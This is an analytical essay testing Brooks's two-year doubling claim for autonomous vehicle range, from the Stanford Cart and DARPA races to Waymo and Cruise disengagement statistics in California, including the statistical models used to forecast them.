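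GPS also let Stanley determine its position better than the Cart could, but Stanley still had to do more than follow a line. On Beer Bottle Pass, the hardest part of the course, it drove on average 66 centimetres to the right of the supplied centre line, and the team suspected that following the line itself would often have been fatal to the vehicle.

Some of the gain may also reflect the number of attempts, because the best of a large field will usually outdo a typical member of it. In *Robotics, Automation, and The Future of Transportation*, Brooks showed "the world's mobile robots in 1977" with pictures from only three laboratories. Stanley was the fastest of 23 starters in 2005.

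Navigation was also a favorable choice of skill, because robots had become unusually good at it. Around the time of Stanley's win, Brooks told The Scientist, in *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward*, that robots had become "pretty good at navigation" over 20 years but that none of them manipulated the environment. He did not present his doubling time as a rate for robotics in general.

### Distance in six hours is a speed

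Because Brooks fixed the time at six hours, his distances are equivalent to average speeds of 3.3 metres an hour for the Cart and 33 kilometres an hour for Stanley. One more doubling gives 67 kilometres an hour in 2007, and a second gives 133 in 2009, which is already fast for a motorway. Extending the line to 2026 gives about 57,000 kilometres an hour, twice the speed of a satellite in low orbit. On public roads, the measure had to level off by about 2009 because of speed limits and the physics of cars, however good robots became. Brooks himself included a slide in which an exponential bends into an S-curve.

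Stanley was already close to this ceiling. On 68.2% of the course, it drove at the speed its software had computed before the start from DARPA's limits and a safe cornering speed. Better perception could have helped mainly on the other 31.8%.

Speed is also a poor guide to ability. Earnest reports that in 1971 another student had the Cart following a white line at about 1.3 kilometres an hour. At that speed it would have covered nearly eight kilometres in six hours, some 325 times as far as in 1979, although the 1979 program was much more capable. Measured from the line-follower, speed increased only 24-fold in 34 years, doubling about every seven years. The line-follower only "worked occasionally", as Moravec put it, so it probably couldn't have kept going for six hours, but a measure of speed doesn't account for reliability.

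### Distance before failure

Range up to the first failure is a better measure because it has no time limit. For the Cart it is still about 20 metres. Stanley finished its race without a failure, so roughly 200 kilometres is a lower bound. The growth factor of 10,000 still holds, but speed no longer limits further doublings.

Brooks did not extend his line to 2026. If the distance doubled every two years from October 2005 to October 2026, it would double 10.5 times, growing by a factor of about 1,450, from 200 kilometres to 290,000. The unrounded doubling time of 1.96 years gives 340,000. The line therefore implies roughly 300,000 kilometres between failures in 2026. By Templeton's figures, an American driver has, on average, more than one minor ding in that distance but less than one police-reported accident.

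This projection is extremely sensitive to the second data point. Thrun and colleagues tracked the average distance between catastrophic failures, meaning situations in which the person at the wheel had to intervene. It was about 1 mile in December 2004 and 20 miles in July 2005. Each of these figures can take the place of Brooks's 200 kilometres:

| Date of the second point | Stanley's distance between failures | Doubling time since the Cart | Line extended to October 2026 |
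|---|---|---|---|
| December 2004 | 1.6 km | 4.0 years | About 70 km |
| July 2005 | 32 km | 2.4 years | About 14,000 km |
| October 2005 | At least 200 km | 2.0 years | About 300,000 km |

The December row is not a fair measure of the whole field, since Stanley was still an early prototype. But the table shows that growth was uneven, with about seven of the 13.3 doublings between the Cart and the race happening within a single project in ten months. With its July reliability and a constant failure rate, Stanley would have had about a 1 in 700 chance of finishing the race.

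The October figure is also uncertain. Stanley had no catastrophic failures in the last 418 miles of testing before the qualifying rounds. A car with a mean range below about 140 miles (225 kilometres) would drive that far without one less than 5% of the time, so Stanley's range was probably longer, but nobody knows by how much. If it was 1,000 kilometres, the doubling time since 1979 falls to 1.7 years and the projection for 2026 rises to about 6 million kilometres. A fivefold uncertainty in the 2005 range therefore becomes a nearly twentyfold uncertainty in the 2026 projection.

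### Which exponential could it have been?

Brooks's three mechanisms for an exponential were growing adoption, a published target and a free ride on another industry.

Adoption came too late to have driven progress for most of the 26 years. Brooks counted no mobile robots in American homes or the American military in the summer of 2002, and more than 3 million in homes and 5,000 in the military by December 2007. The research community did grow, and Brooks lists private companies and foreign governments among the later funders of work that began with American government agencies. More researchers and more money probably helped, but that is a weaker claim than saying that robots improved in proportion to the number in use, and the two endpoints can't test it.

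A published target explains more, at least for the final stretch. Nobody had issued a schedule for the range of robots, as Moore had for the components on a chip. But Congress wanted a third of ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, according to *DARPA Grand Challenge at 21* (Buntz, 2025), and DARPA responded with a prize. The rules specified a course of up to 175 miles and a limit of ten hours. After nobody finished the first race in 2004, DARPA doubled the prize and set a new date, so the teams knew what performance they needed and by when. This fits Stanley's rapid improvement in 2005. However, the race was only announced in 2003, so it can't explain the previous 24 years, and a single target produces a jump rather than a series of doublings. The length of the course also largely determined Brooks's second data point, since the winner of a 50-kilometre race would have driven 50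 kilometres.

The third mechanism, in which robots improve because computing does, seems to fit the growth in distance very well. At Brooks's rate of 1.45 times a year, the computing power that a dollar buys grew by a factor of about 16,000 in 26 years, close to the factor of 10,000 for distance.

The explanation is plausible for speed. The Cart spent nearly all its time waiting for the computer, which had about a thousandth of the power of a 2002 PC, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *First Robot 3D Mapping and Navigation in Ordinary Settings*. If three such PCs had shared the work perfectly, and the camera and motors had kept up, the 15-minute pause for each metre would have shrunk to 0.3 seconds, which allows about 12 kilometres an hour. (Earnest rates the computer at 2.5 MIPS instead of 1, which would lower the speed to about 5 kilometres an hour.) Stanley averaged 31 kilometres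 an hour, so faster computers could account for most of the gain in speed on a logarithmic scale.

Faster computers don't account for the gain in reliability. At 12 kilometres an hour, the Cart's program would still have gone wrong every 20 metres or so, which is every six seconds. A faster computer would have dealt with the moving shadows but not with the bug. Stanley is an even clearer example. Its distance between failures grew more than a hundredfold in the ten months before the race, while computing power per dollar, at Brooks's rate, grew by about 36%. Most of the failures in testing were software problems, and Thrun and colleagues credit machine learning and extensive testing for much of their success. Cheap computing was necessary, because a 1979 computer couldn't have processed Stanley's laser and camera data in time, but the car went from failing every mile to finishing the race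 mostly because the team found and fixed errors.

Relying on another industry's progress also works only as long as that progress keeps its pace. In the same lecture, Brooks extrapolated from a few years of iPod storage capacities that $400 would buy 40 million gigabytes of pocket storage in 2025, but nothing on sale that year came close.

If range followed computing power by a fixed rule, the same rule should hold for other robots. Carnegie Mellon's Navlabs, a series of five self-driving vehicles, provide a rough check. *Five CMU Navlabs* (Moravec, 1998) reports that they progressed from 10 metres to 5,000 kilometres between 1986 and 1996, while their computers went from 1 to 100 MIPS. The longest distance was a road journey with people on board, so it is not a distance before failure. Taken at face value, though, the distance doubled 19 times while computing power doubled fewer than seven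 times. Each doubling of computing power therefore went with a sevenfold increase in distance, compared with slightly less than a doubling between the Cart and Stanley. Because these ratios differ so much, the close match in Brooks's comparison is probably at least partly luck.

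## The races and road trials that the comparison leaves out

Brooks compared two results 26 years apart and left out what other robots did in between. At least three more results from that period belong on the same chart, and DARPA held another race in 2007. Depending on which two results one compares, the distance doubled every five months, doubled every 23 years, or shrank.

### Munich to Odense, 1995

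Ten years before Stanley's race, a Mercedes saloon called VaMP drove itself most of the way from Munich to Odense in Denmark, in traffic on public motorways. Ernst Dickmanns's group at the Bundeswehr University in Munich had built the car and was taking it to a project meeting in Odense. Dickmanns (2015), in *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving*, reports that VaMP drove more than 1,600 kilometres autonomously, about 95% of the distance it attempted. Five stretches were longer than 100 kilometres, and the longest was close to 160. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *Prof. Schmidhuber's highlights of robot car history*, gives the longest as 158 kilometres without human intervention.

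VaMP sensed the road only with forward-facing black-and-white cameras. Its software detected edges and the shades of grey next to them, and used these to locate lane markings and other vehicles. It controlled both steering and speed, whereas Carnegie Mellon's Navlab 5, which had crossed America earlier that year, had only steered. According to Dyna-Vision's *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, the car also changed lanes more than 400 times, each time at the safety driver's request, because the software did not monitor the road behind. VaMP reached 180 kilometres an hour on an empty stretch, but there the driver had to watch for distant obstacles himself. Dickmanns explains in *Vehicles Capable of Dynamic Vision* that the cameras could observe traffic up to about 100 metres away, a distance a car covers in two seconds at 180 kilometres an hour.

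VaMP could not handle roadworks. German road crews paint temporary lanes in yellow over the usual white ones, and the two look the same in a black-and-white picture. The driver had to take over until the roadworks ended. Cars that cut in just ahead also caused trouble, because the cameras detected them too late.

The 158 kilometres were therefore the longest stretch of a long trip, not a typical one. Dickmanns's group reported a mean distance of about 9 kilometres between system resets. At a constant failure rate, a car with that mean would exceed 100 kilometres about once in 67,000 stretches, but VaMP did so five times in fewer than 200. Its failure rate must have varied with the road, with failure very unlikely on open motorway and nearly certain at roadworks.

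Whether these numbers support a two-year doubling depends on which one goes on the chart. Brooks's line passes through about 6 kilometres in late 1995. The record of 158 kilometres is some 25 times higher, which would mean that robots were far ahead of the line in 1995 and then made almost no progress for ten years. The mean of 9 kilometres lies almost on the line. But the system recovered from more than half of its resets without help, so the mean distance between human interventions was probably around 18 kilometres or a little more, about three times the line.

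VaMP's predecessor, the van VaMoRs, drove itself more than 20 kilometres on an empty stretch of Autobahn in 1987 (Dickmanns 2002). That was a thousand times the Cart's distance, eight years later.

### Three DARPA races

DARPA started the races partly because it did not want to wait for Moore's law. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) describes earlier research vehicles as very slow because their software needed so much computation. The researchers kept working on harder terrain, assuming that better chips would provide the speed later. The agency offered $1 million to get speeds of 15 to 20 miles an hour.

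No vehicle came close to winning the prize in March 2004. Fifteen vehicles qualified, two withdrew before the start, and four got no further than the starting area, where one circled the wrong way and another hit a wall. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm went farthest, stopping at mile 7.4 (11.9 kilometres) of a 142-mile course. DARPA later rounded this distance to about 7 miles in DARPA (2006) and to 7.5 miles in DARPA (2014). According to Carnegie Mellon University's *No team finishes DARPA’s Grand Challenge, but look how far they’ve come*, Sandstorm was six inches off on a hairpin bend, and its outside wheels went over the edge of the road.

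Nineteen months later, five of the 23 starters completed a 132-mile course, and all but one of the 23 got further than Sandstorm had. Four of the five finished within the ten-hour limit. The fifth, a truck called TerraMax, still had 50 miles to go at sunset, so officials halted it for the night and let it finish the next morning. DARPA concluded that all the vehicles had been mechanically capable of finishing and that the contest had largely been "a software race".

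For the Urban Challenge of November 2007, DARPA moved the contest to the streets of Victorville, California. The vehicles had to merge, pass, park and handle intersections in traffic. Six of the 11 finalists finished. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won after covering about 55 miles at an average of 14 miles an hour while obeying California's traffic laws, according to Electronic Design's *Boss Collects $2 Million Paycheck In DARPA Urban Challenge*.

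A car could be in a collision and still finish. MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared* (2007) describes how Cornell's car, Skynet, stopped in the middle of the road. MIT's car, Talos, took it for a stationary object and began to pass, and Skynet then started moving again and hit Talos. Both cars finished, but whether they covered the whole course in a single run depends on whether a collision ends a run or only a breakdown or a judge's order does.

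### Doubling times by choice of end points

The table below gives the doubling times calculated from the Cart's 20 metres in 1979 and the results so far. For 1995 it uses the record of 158 kilometres, because the other figures are also best runs.

| From | To | Growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, 1979 | VaMP, 1995 | 7,900 | 15 months |
| Cart, 1979 | Sandstorm, 2004 | 600 | 2.7 years |
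| Cart, 1979 | Stanley, 2005 | 10,600 | 1.9 years |
| Cart, 1979 | Boss, 2007 | 4,400 | 2.3 years |
| VaMP, 1995 | Sandstorm, 2004 | 0.08 | Halves every 2.2 years |
| VaMP, 1995 | Stanley, 2005 | 1.3 | 23 years |
| Sandstorm, 2004 | Stanley, 2005 | 18 | 4.5 months |
| Stanley, 2005 | Boss, 2007 | 0.42 | Halves every 20 months |

The four rows that start with the Cart give fairly similar doubling times, between 15 months and 2.7 years, mostly because the Cart was so slow and so long ago. Any later vehicle that drove between ten and a few hundred kilometres gives a growth factor of hundreds or thousands, which is ten or so doublings over about 25 years, or roughly two years each. The rows that start later don't have such a slow, early starting point, and their doubling times disagree completely.

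Even the modest disagreement among the first four rows becomes huge in a forecast. If the distance had kept doubling every 15 months after 1995, it would reach about 5 billion kilometres in October 2026, compared with about 400 kilometres at the rate of growth from VaMP to Stanley.

### A kilometre is not a fixed unit

Nobody believes that robots became 13 times worse at driving between 1995 and 2004. The distances fell because the tasks were different. Farmer and Lafond call this the problem of finding invariant units, and consider it ubiquitous in technological forecasting. Their favourable example is electricity, because a kilowatt-hour of 1960 is the same as a kilowatt-hour of today, although cleaner and safer power costs more to generate. Television sets are a bad example because they have improved so much that the price of "a television" refers to different things in different decades.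 A kilometre of autonomous driving is more like a television than a kilowatt-hour:

| Vehicle | Road | Other traffic | Help from people or maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, 1979 | Rooms with obstacles | None | A destination |
| VaMoRs, 1987 | Autobahn | None | Lane markings |
| VaMP, 1995 | Autobahn | Normal | Lane markings, and a driver who requested lane changes and took over at roadworks |
| Sandstorm, 2004 | Desert tracks and mountain roads | None | Waypoints and a route that people had edited |
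| Stanley, 2005 | Desert tracks and mountain roads | None | Waypoints, a corridor and speed limits |
| Boss, 2007 | Town streets | Moving vehicles | A course with fixed rules |

A motorway is in many ways the easiest kind of road, with clear markings, gentle curves and no oncoming traffic or pedestrians, so Dickmanns's group chose it for its first experiments. In 1997 Dickmanns still considered city traffic too complex for the computers of the day. But VaMP had to cope with other drivers at 130 kilometres an hour, which Stanley never did. Schmidhuber emphasises this difference and adds that Stanley's team knew the types of obstacle in advance. On the other hand, Stanley had nobody on board to take over if it met an unfamiliar marking, and its road sometimes ran along a ledge above a drop.

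Schmidhuber also credits hardware with most of the progress in robot control. By his estimate, a dollar bought about 1,000 times as much computing speed in 2005 as in Dickmanns's time. If so, the best distance grew by a third while computing speed per dollar grew a thousandfold. If the extra computing went into a harder task rather than a longer one, as he could fairly argue, then neither the distance nor its doubling time measures the progress.

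The vehicles in the two desert races were also prepared differently from their predecessors. Before Sandstorm's run, a Scientific American reporter watched 14 "route editors" go over the course metre by metre with satellite images and terrain models, setting the best speed and direction for each part. Dickmanns's team had no such map of the route to Odense.

The order of the obstacles also affects how far a vehicle gets. In 2004 the four best vehicles all stopped between miles 5.2 and 7.4, three of them on a steep hill or mountain road. The 2005 course began on a dry lake bed and had its worst mountain pass at the end. A car that couldn't climb a mountain road would have gone about 6 miles in the first race but might have gone 100 in the second. Some of the improvement between the races may therefore be due to the layout of the courses.

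### Estimating a range from one run

Even if all the vehicles had done the same task, each result would still be a single run, which is a poor guide to a vehicle's mean range. Sandstorm, for example, travelled 12 kilometres. Assuming a constant failure rate, it would have had only a 2.5% chance of getting that far if its mean range were 3.25 kilometres, and only a 2.5% chance of failing that soon if its mean range were 475 kilometres. The 95% confidence interval for its mean range therefore runs from about 3 to 475 kilometres.

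That is a factor of about 146, or more than seven doublings. At Brooks's rate, seven doublings take 14 years, so a single run isn't enough to tell whether a vehicle is on schedule or seven years ahead or behind. For the row from the Cart to Sandstorm, the doubling time is 2.7 years, but the uncertainty about Sandstorm alone gives a range of 1.7 to 3.3 years.

Stanley's finish sets no upper limit on its mean range and only a weak lower one. A vehicle with a mean range of 71 kilometres would still have a 5% chance of finishing a 212-kilometre course. Because 71 kilometres is well below 475 kilometres, the best runs of 2004 and 2005 don't by themselves prove that the 2005 car was more reliable than the 2004 car.

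Both were also the best of their fields, and the best of many runs is likely to have been partly lucky. The 13 vehicles that attempted the 2004 race covered about 29 miles between them and all failed, an average of one failure every 2.2 miles. If all 13 had been equally good, with a mean range of 2.2 miles and a constant failure rate, the best run would on average have been 7.1 miles. The actual best, Sandstorm's, was 7.4 miles, so the distance alone provides no evidence that Sandstorm was better than the others. The vehicles probably weren't equally good, though, since four barely left the starting area and Carnegie Mellon had prepared more thoroughly than anyone else.

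Using the whole field, with its 13 failures, narrows the 95% interval for the mean range in 2004 from a factor of 146 to a factor of three (1.4 to 4.2 miles). In the qualifying round, eight of the 19 vehicles that tried a 1.4-mile test course completed it, which implies a mean range of about 1.6 miles, within that interval.

In 2005 the 23 vehicles covered 1,112 miles and 18 of them failed, or one failure every 62 miles, with an interval of roughly 40 to 105. This correctly includes the five finishers' miles without counting their finishes as failures. Even from the top of the 2004 interval to the bottom of the 2005 interval, the mean range grew more than ninefold in 19 months, and the central estimates imply a doubling every four months. The median distance among the starters rose about as fast, from 0.75 to 26 miles.

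The sudden improvement between the two desert races was therefore real and not limited to the winner, although the gentler start of the 2005 course contributed an unknown share. It was also much faster than any exponential growth that could have held since 1979. If range had doubled every four months from then on, the Cart's 20 metres would have become 200 kilometres by early 1984.

For 2007, only the share of finishers is easy to use. Six of 11 robots finished the 55-mile course, which corresponds to a mean range of about 90 miles. The same method gives 87 miles for 2005, when five of 23 finished a 132-mile course. That is more than the 62 miles above because a mixed field contains a few very good vehicles and many poor ones. On this measure, the range stayed about the same while the robots moved from empty desert to town traffic. They progressed by handling harder conditions, which the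 chart of best distances shows as a decline.

### The error bar on a trend

Under one common model of the noise, Brooks was justified in ignoring the points in the middle. If the noise behaves differently, the obvious criticism that he should have fitted a line to all the points may be right.

In the usual regression, each measurement misses the true trend line by some random amount, and the next measurement starts afresh. Farmer and Lafond used a different model for technology costs, the random walk with drift. Applied to distance, with y as the logarithm of the distance in year t, it is

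yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ, the drift, is the steady yearly improvement, and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. The effect of each shock lasts, so if a clever idea makes this year's vehicles twice as good as expected, next year's vehicles start from that higher level.

To estimate μ from m yearly changes, one takes their average. When the changes are added up, every value in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels out, which leaves

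estimated μ = (last y − first y) ÷ m

This is Brooks's calculation. In this model, the two end points give the best available estimate of the growth rate, and the omitted results would not change it.

The omitted results are needed for the error bar. A forecast τ years ahead can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will arrive, one each year, and their variances add up to K² × τ. The estimate of μ is also off, with a variance of K²/m, and the forecast multiplies this mistake by τ, which contributes K² × τ²/m. The expected squared error is therefore

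K² × (τ + τ²/m)

If K has to be estimated, an additional factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3) applies. K measures how much the yearly changes scatter around their average. Brooks's comparison uses only two end points, which give the average change but not the scatter, so it can't show how reliable its growth rate is.

Adding the results from 1987, 1995 and 2004 makes the calculation possible, provided the formula uses the 26 years covered as m to allow for the uneven gaps. The drift is 0.51 doublings a year, as before. K is about 2.5 doublings, as if the distance rose or fell by a factor of nearly six in a typical year. The standard error of the drift is then 0.50 doublings a year, almost as large as the drift, so this robot series would have failed Farmer and Lafond's test for significant improvement. By their figures, the trend for transistors is about 13 standard errors away from zero.

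Robots obviously improved after 1979, so the failure points to a problem with the data. Most of the scatter comes from comparing motorways with deserts, and the formula treats each change of task as a shock to the technology. The model also wrongly treats bad luck as permanent. Sandstorm missed its bend by six inches, but that mistake did not carry over to the cars of 2005. An ordinary regression through the same five points treats such bad luck as temporary and gives a doubling time of 2.7 years. That is fairly close to Brooks's two years, so the estimate of past growth depends less on the choice of method than the forecast does.

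The forecast depends heavily on the size of K. Extending Brooks's line gives roughly 300,000 kilometres in October 2026, 21 years after Stanley's win. With the scatter of the actual results, one standard error is nearly 16 doublings, a factor of about 50,000, so a range of one standard error either side runs from 6 kilometres to 15 billion kilometres.

A more favourable assumption is that a properly measured range would be no noisier than other technologies. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks, and one that doubles every two years typically has a K of about 0.4 doublings. One standard error is then a factor of six, and the forecast becomes 50,000 to 1.8 million kilometres. This is probably the best case for a line through two points, and it relies on noise estimated from the costs of chemicals, electronics and power plants.

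### Brooks's iPod forecast

Extrapolating from clean data can still fail. In the lecture that discusses the Cart and Stanley, Brooks listed the storage of an iPod costing about $400: 10 gigabytes in mid-2003, 20 a year later, 80 in September 2006 and 160 in September 2007. He expressed the trend as 10 gigabytes × 2^(year − 2003). The 22 doublings to 2025 give 42 million gigabytes, which he rounded to 40 petabytes. He concluded that future robots could carry enormous databases without a network connection.

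The trend had already stalled by the last entry on the slide, a 120-gigabyte iPod that sold for $249 in September 2008 and offered only about 5% more storage per dollar than the year before. Apple stopped making iPods in 2022. The iPhone with the most storage in 2025 held 2,000 gigabytes, a twenty-thousandth of the forecast, and cost about $2,000.

Brooks later used the forecast as a warning. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, a 2017 essay for MIT Technology Review, he described "exponentialism", the habit of assuming that an exponential used in an argument will continue. He had shown the iPod figures to sponsors when he was raising money for his laboratory at MIT. By 2017 the trend implied 160,000 gigabytes, and the best iPhone had 256. (His table in the essay starts a year earlier than the one in the lecture, so its four doublings took five years, and even the yearly doubling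 depends on an end point.)

The essay says exponentials end when they reach a physical limit or when nobody needs more. Brooks argued that Moore's law lasted as long as it did because a circuit only has to distinguish charge from no charge, which remains possible as components shrink until they hold too few electrons. In the iPod's case, there was little point in paying for further doublings once it could hold any reasonable person's music, photos and videos. Storage kept getting cheaper, and by 2017 a pocket-sized hard disk with several thousand gigabytes cost well under $400, although its capacity was still far below the trend.

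He could not have anticipated the size of the 2017 shortfall from Farmer and Lafond's formula. With four yearly changes, a ten-year horizon and the noise they measured for hard disks, the formula gives a typical error of a factor of between six and seven, but the real shortfall was a factor of more than 600. The formula allows for shocks of the kind that have already happened, but not for customers losing interest. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break, and found such breaks too rare and too small to ruin forecasts across their 53 technologies, but that offers little reassurance to someone forecasting a single technology from one trend.

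No passenger needs a journey of 300,000 kilometres, so extending a vehicle's longest run beyond a day's driving has little commercial value. But increasing the distance between crashes is still valuable well past that point, because a fleet of thousands of cars covers 300,000 kilometres in a day.

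## California's disengagement reports

Each vehicle in DARPA's races had only one run, but a company that tests on public roads drives hundreds of thousands of miles a year, with enough failures to estimate the average distance between them. Between 2014 and 2026, California required these companies to tell its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) how far their cars had driven themselves and how often the self-driving systems had disengaged. Claims Journal (2020) called the results a selective snapshot, but also the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, reported nine times as many miles per disengagement in 2018 as in 2015. The figure then fluctuated and was lower in 2025 than in 2020.

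### What companies had to report

Under the California Code of Regulations, every company with a testing permit filed a report by 1 January for the twelve months to the end of November. For each disengagement, the company gave the type of road, the cause, whether there was a driver in the car, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had ended the autonomous mode. It also listed each vehicle's autonomous miles by month.

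The reports left out a lot of driving. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), companies did not have to report disengagements on private roads, in other states, in simulations or in systems that need constant human supervision, so takeovers by Tesla owners don't appear. They also didn't have to report those that happened under a deployment permit, which a company needs to sell rides to the public.

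Companies also had to judge which takeovers had been necessary for safety and therefore had to be reported. Waymo (2016) said in its filing that its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons, and it reported 124 disengagements for 2016. If the total was 5,000, for example, counting them all would have given one disengagement every 127 miles instead of one every 5,128. After a driver took over, Waymo's engineers replayed the event in a simulator to predict what the car would have done, and used the result to judge whether the event mattered for safety.

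Waymo's reading had some support, because the California DMV had written that it worded the definition to keep companies from reporting "each common or routine disengagement". But the agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2026 regulations described the same rule as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". Given these conflicting descriptions, two companies could easily have followed the rule differently.

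### Waymo from 2015 to 2025

| Year to November | Test miles in California | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 (14 months) | 424,331 | 341 | 1,244 |
| 2016 | 635,868 | 124 | 5,128 |
| 2017 | 352,000 | 63 | 5,595 |
| 2018 | 1.2 million | About 110 | 11,017 |
| 2020 | 629,000 | 21 | 29,945 |
| 2021 | 2.3 million | 292 | About 7,900 |
| 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |

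Waymo reported the mileages and rates up to 2018, and Techdirt's *Slowing Down Driverless Cars Would Be A Fatal Mistake* gives the count for 2017. The later rows come from secondary accounts of the filings. The 2020 rate is from Crowe (2021), *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, and the mileages for 2020 and 2021 are from Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *California DMV Stats Reveal Autonomous Driving Safety Efforts*. The 2025 row is from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*, an article by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog.

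Between 2015 and 2016, the distance between disengagements grew by a factor of 4.1, or about two doublings in a year. Waymo's *Accelerating the pace of learning* presents this as a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 disengagements per 1,000 miles. Waymo reported in a later post that the rate was 0.09 in 2018, so the distance had doubled about every 21 months since 2016 (22 using the unrounded figures). It grew by 9% in 2017, a change small enough to be chance, and then almost exactly doubled in 2018.

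Waymo's average distance between disengagements rose to nearly 30,000 miles in 2020 and then fell by almost three quarters in 2021. At the 2020 rate, Waymo would have had about 77 disengagements in 2021, but it had 292, far more than chance would explain. Waymo attributed the increase to introducing a new vehicle. According to Consumer Watchdog, the distance was longer in 2025 than in 2024, but it was still more than a third below the 2020 figure.

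The 2020 peak is uncertain because it is based on only 21 disengagements. Assuming a constant failure rate, that count is compatible with a true range of about 20,000 to 48,000 miles, while the 174 disengagements in 2025 are compatible with 17,000 to 22,000. If the cars had been equally reliable in both years, a gap at least as large as the reported one would occur about 6% of the time.

The doubling time again depends on the end points. From 2015 to 2025 it is 2.5 years, near Brooks's figure for the Cart and Stanley, but more than half of the four doublings in that decade happened in the first year. The doubling time is 4.7 years if measured from 2016 and 8.7 years if measured from 2018. If the pace of 2016 to 2018 had continued, Waymo would have reached about 160,000 miles per disengagement in 2025, eight times what it reported.

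Extended from Stanley's 200 kilometres in 2005, Brooks's own line reaches about 16,000 kilometres in the middle of Waymo's 2018 reporting year, close to Waymo's actual figure of 17,700. For 2025 it gives about 180,000 kilometres, but Waymo reported 31,000. Neither comparison is a proper test of the line, because a disengagement in Californian traffic is a different event from a failure in the desert, but anyone who had checked the line in 2018 would have had good reason to trust it.

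### Where the first two doublings came from

In its 2016 filing, Waymo divided its disengagements into two groups. In the first, the car detected a fault in itself and handed control to the driver. The car ran thousands of checks on itself every second. Typical faults were a broken wire between the main and backup computers, an odd reading from the accelerometers or GPS, or an anomaly in the monitoring of the steering or brakes. In the second, the driver decided to take over, and Waymo judged that safety had required it.

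| Per 1,000 miles | 2015 | 2016 | Doubling time of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car detected a fault | 0.64 | 0.07 | 4 months |
| Driver took over for safety | 0.16 | 0.13 | 40 months |
| All reported disengagements | 0.80 | 0.20 | 6 months |

About 95% of the improvement came from a drop in faults the cars detected in themselves. The rate of safety takeovers by drivers fell by only 19% per mile, from about 70 in 424,000 miles to about 80 in 636,000, and that change could be chance. So there is no clear evidence that Waymo's cars got better at avoiding situations that alarmed their drivers in the year its overall figure quadrupled.

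Fixing wires and sensors is still progress, since a car without a driver can't hand over control when its computers lose contact. But the rate of self-detected faults also depends on how sensitive the checks are. A company that relaxed its thresholds would report fewer disengagements even if its cars hadn't improved. Waymo wrote that it set its thresholds conservatively, and there is no evidence that it relaxed them.

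The listed causes are also mixed. Of the 124 disengagements in 2016, Waymo attributed 51 to software discrepancies, 30 to unwanted manoeuvres, 20 to perception, six to wrong predictions of what others would do, and ten to reckless behaviour by other road users. No improvement to the car could have prevented that recklessness.

### Cruise's faster climb

Cruise, the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors, started with far fewer miles per disengagement than Waymo but improved much faster. In 2016 it drove about 10,000 miles in California with 18.51 disengagements per 1,000 miles, or one every 54 miles, according to Electronic Design's *California releases report on Waymo autonomous-vehicle disengagements* (2017). In 2019 it had 68 disengagements in 831,040 miles, or one every 12,221 miles, according to Hawkins's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*. Crowe gives 28,520 miles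 per disengagement for 2020, by which time Cruise had almost caught up with Waymo, whose figure was 95 times Cruise's in 2016.

In a later year, Cruise had nine disengagements in 863,111 miles, or one every 96,000, according to *Want to see how fast autonomous vehicle ASICs have improved*, a blog post by the chip designer EnSilica. With so few events, the estimate is uncertain, ranging from about 50,000 to 210,000 miles per disengagement. The year must be between 2021 and 2023, since Cruise lost its driverless permits in 2023, so the distance had doubled every six to eight months since 2016. As with the Stanford Cart, growth was fast because the starting point was very low.

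EnSilica presented the data as a sign of how much specialised chips had improved. If better chips had caused the gain, it should roughly match the growth in computing power. But between 2019 and that later year, Cruise's distance grew nearly eightfold, while computing power per dollar, at Brooks's rate of 1.45 times a year, would have grown at most 4.4-fold. A company can put a bigger computer in its cars, but it can also change their software, their routes and its drivers' instructions, and the reports don't separate the effects of these changes.

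Cruise had serious problems despite its excellent figures. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) recounts that in August 2023, days after Cruise was approved for 24-hour commercial service, its cars blocked emergency crews and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire engine. In October a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. Cruise never regained its permit to operate without a driver. The paper adds that the DMV knew of stranded driverless cars only from social media and the news, so its official reports had missed a common type of failure.

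### Forecasting the next disengagement

Software engineers have a more principled way to extend such a series than drawing a line through the yearly averages, called a software reliability growth model. It predicts future failures from the record of past ones, assuming that a program contains faults that each cause failures at random. Programmers fix each fault when it shows up, so failures tend to come further apart.

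One of the best-known versions, the Musa-Okumoto model, assumes that each failure lowers the failure rate by the same percentage:

λ = λ₀ × e^(−θμ)

Here λ is the failure rate per mile, λ₀ is its starting value, μ is the expected number of failures so far, and θ describes how much each repair helps. Since λ is also the rate at which μ grows with the miles driven, x, one can solve for μ:

μ(x) = (1/θ) × ln(1 + λ₀θx)

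The expected distance between failures is 1/λ, which works out as

r(x) = 1/λ₀ + θx

In this model, range grows linearly with test miles, not exponentially. Each failure raises the range by the same percentage, but failures become less frequent as the range grows, so each test mile adds the same amount of range on average. After the early stages, doubling the range requires doubling the total test miles. The failure rate therefore halves with each doubling of cumulative miles, which is Wright's law applied to failures. The range would double at regular intervals only if the company's total mileage did too.

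Waymo's distance between disengagements was at first surprisingly close to proportional to its total mileage. In each year from 2015 to 2018, it was between 0.45% and 0.7% of all the miles Waymo had reported in California by the middle of that year. The pattern no longer held in 2025. By the middle of that year the total was more than 7 million miles, even without counting 2019 or 2022 to 2024, so 0.45% would have been at least 32,000 miles between disengagements. Waymo averaged 19,234.

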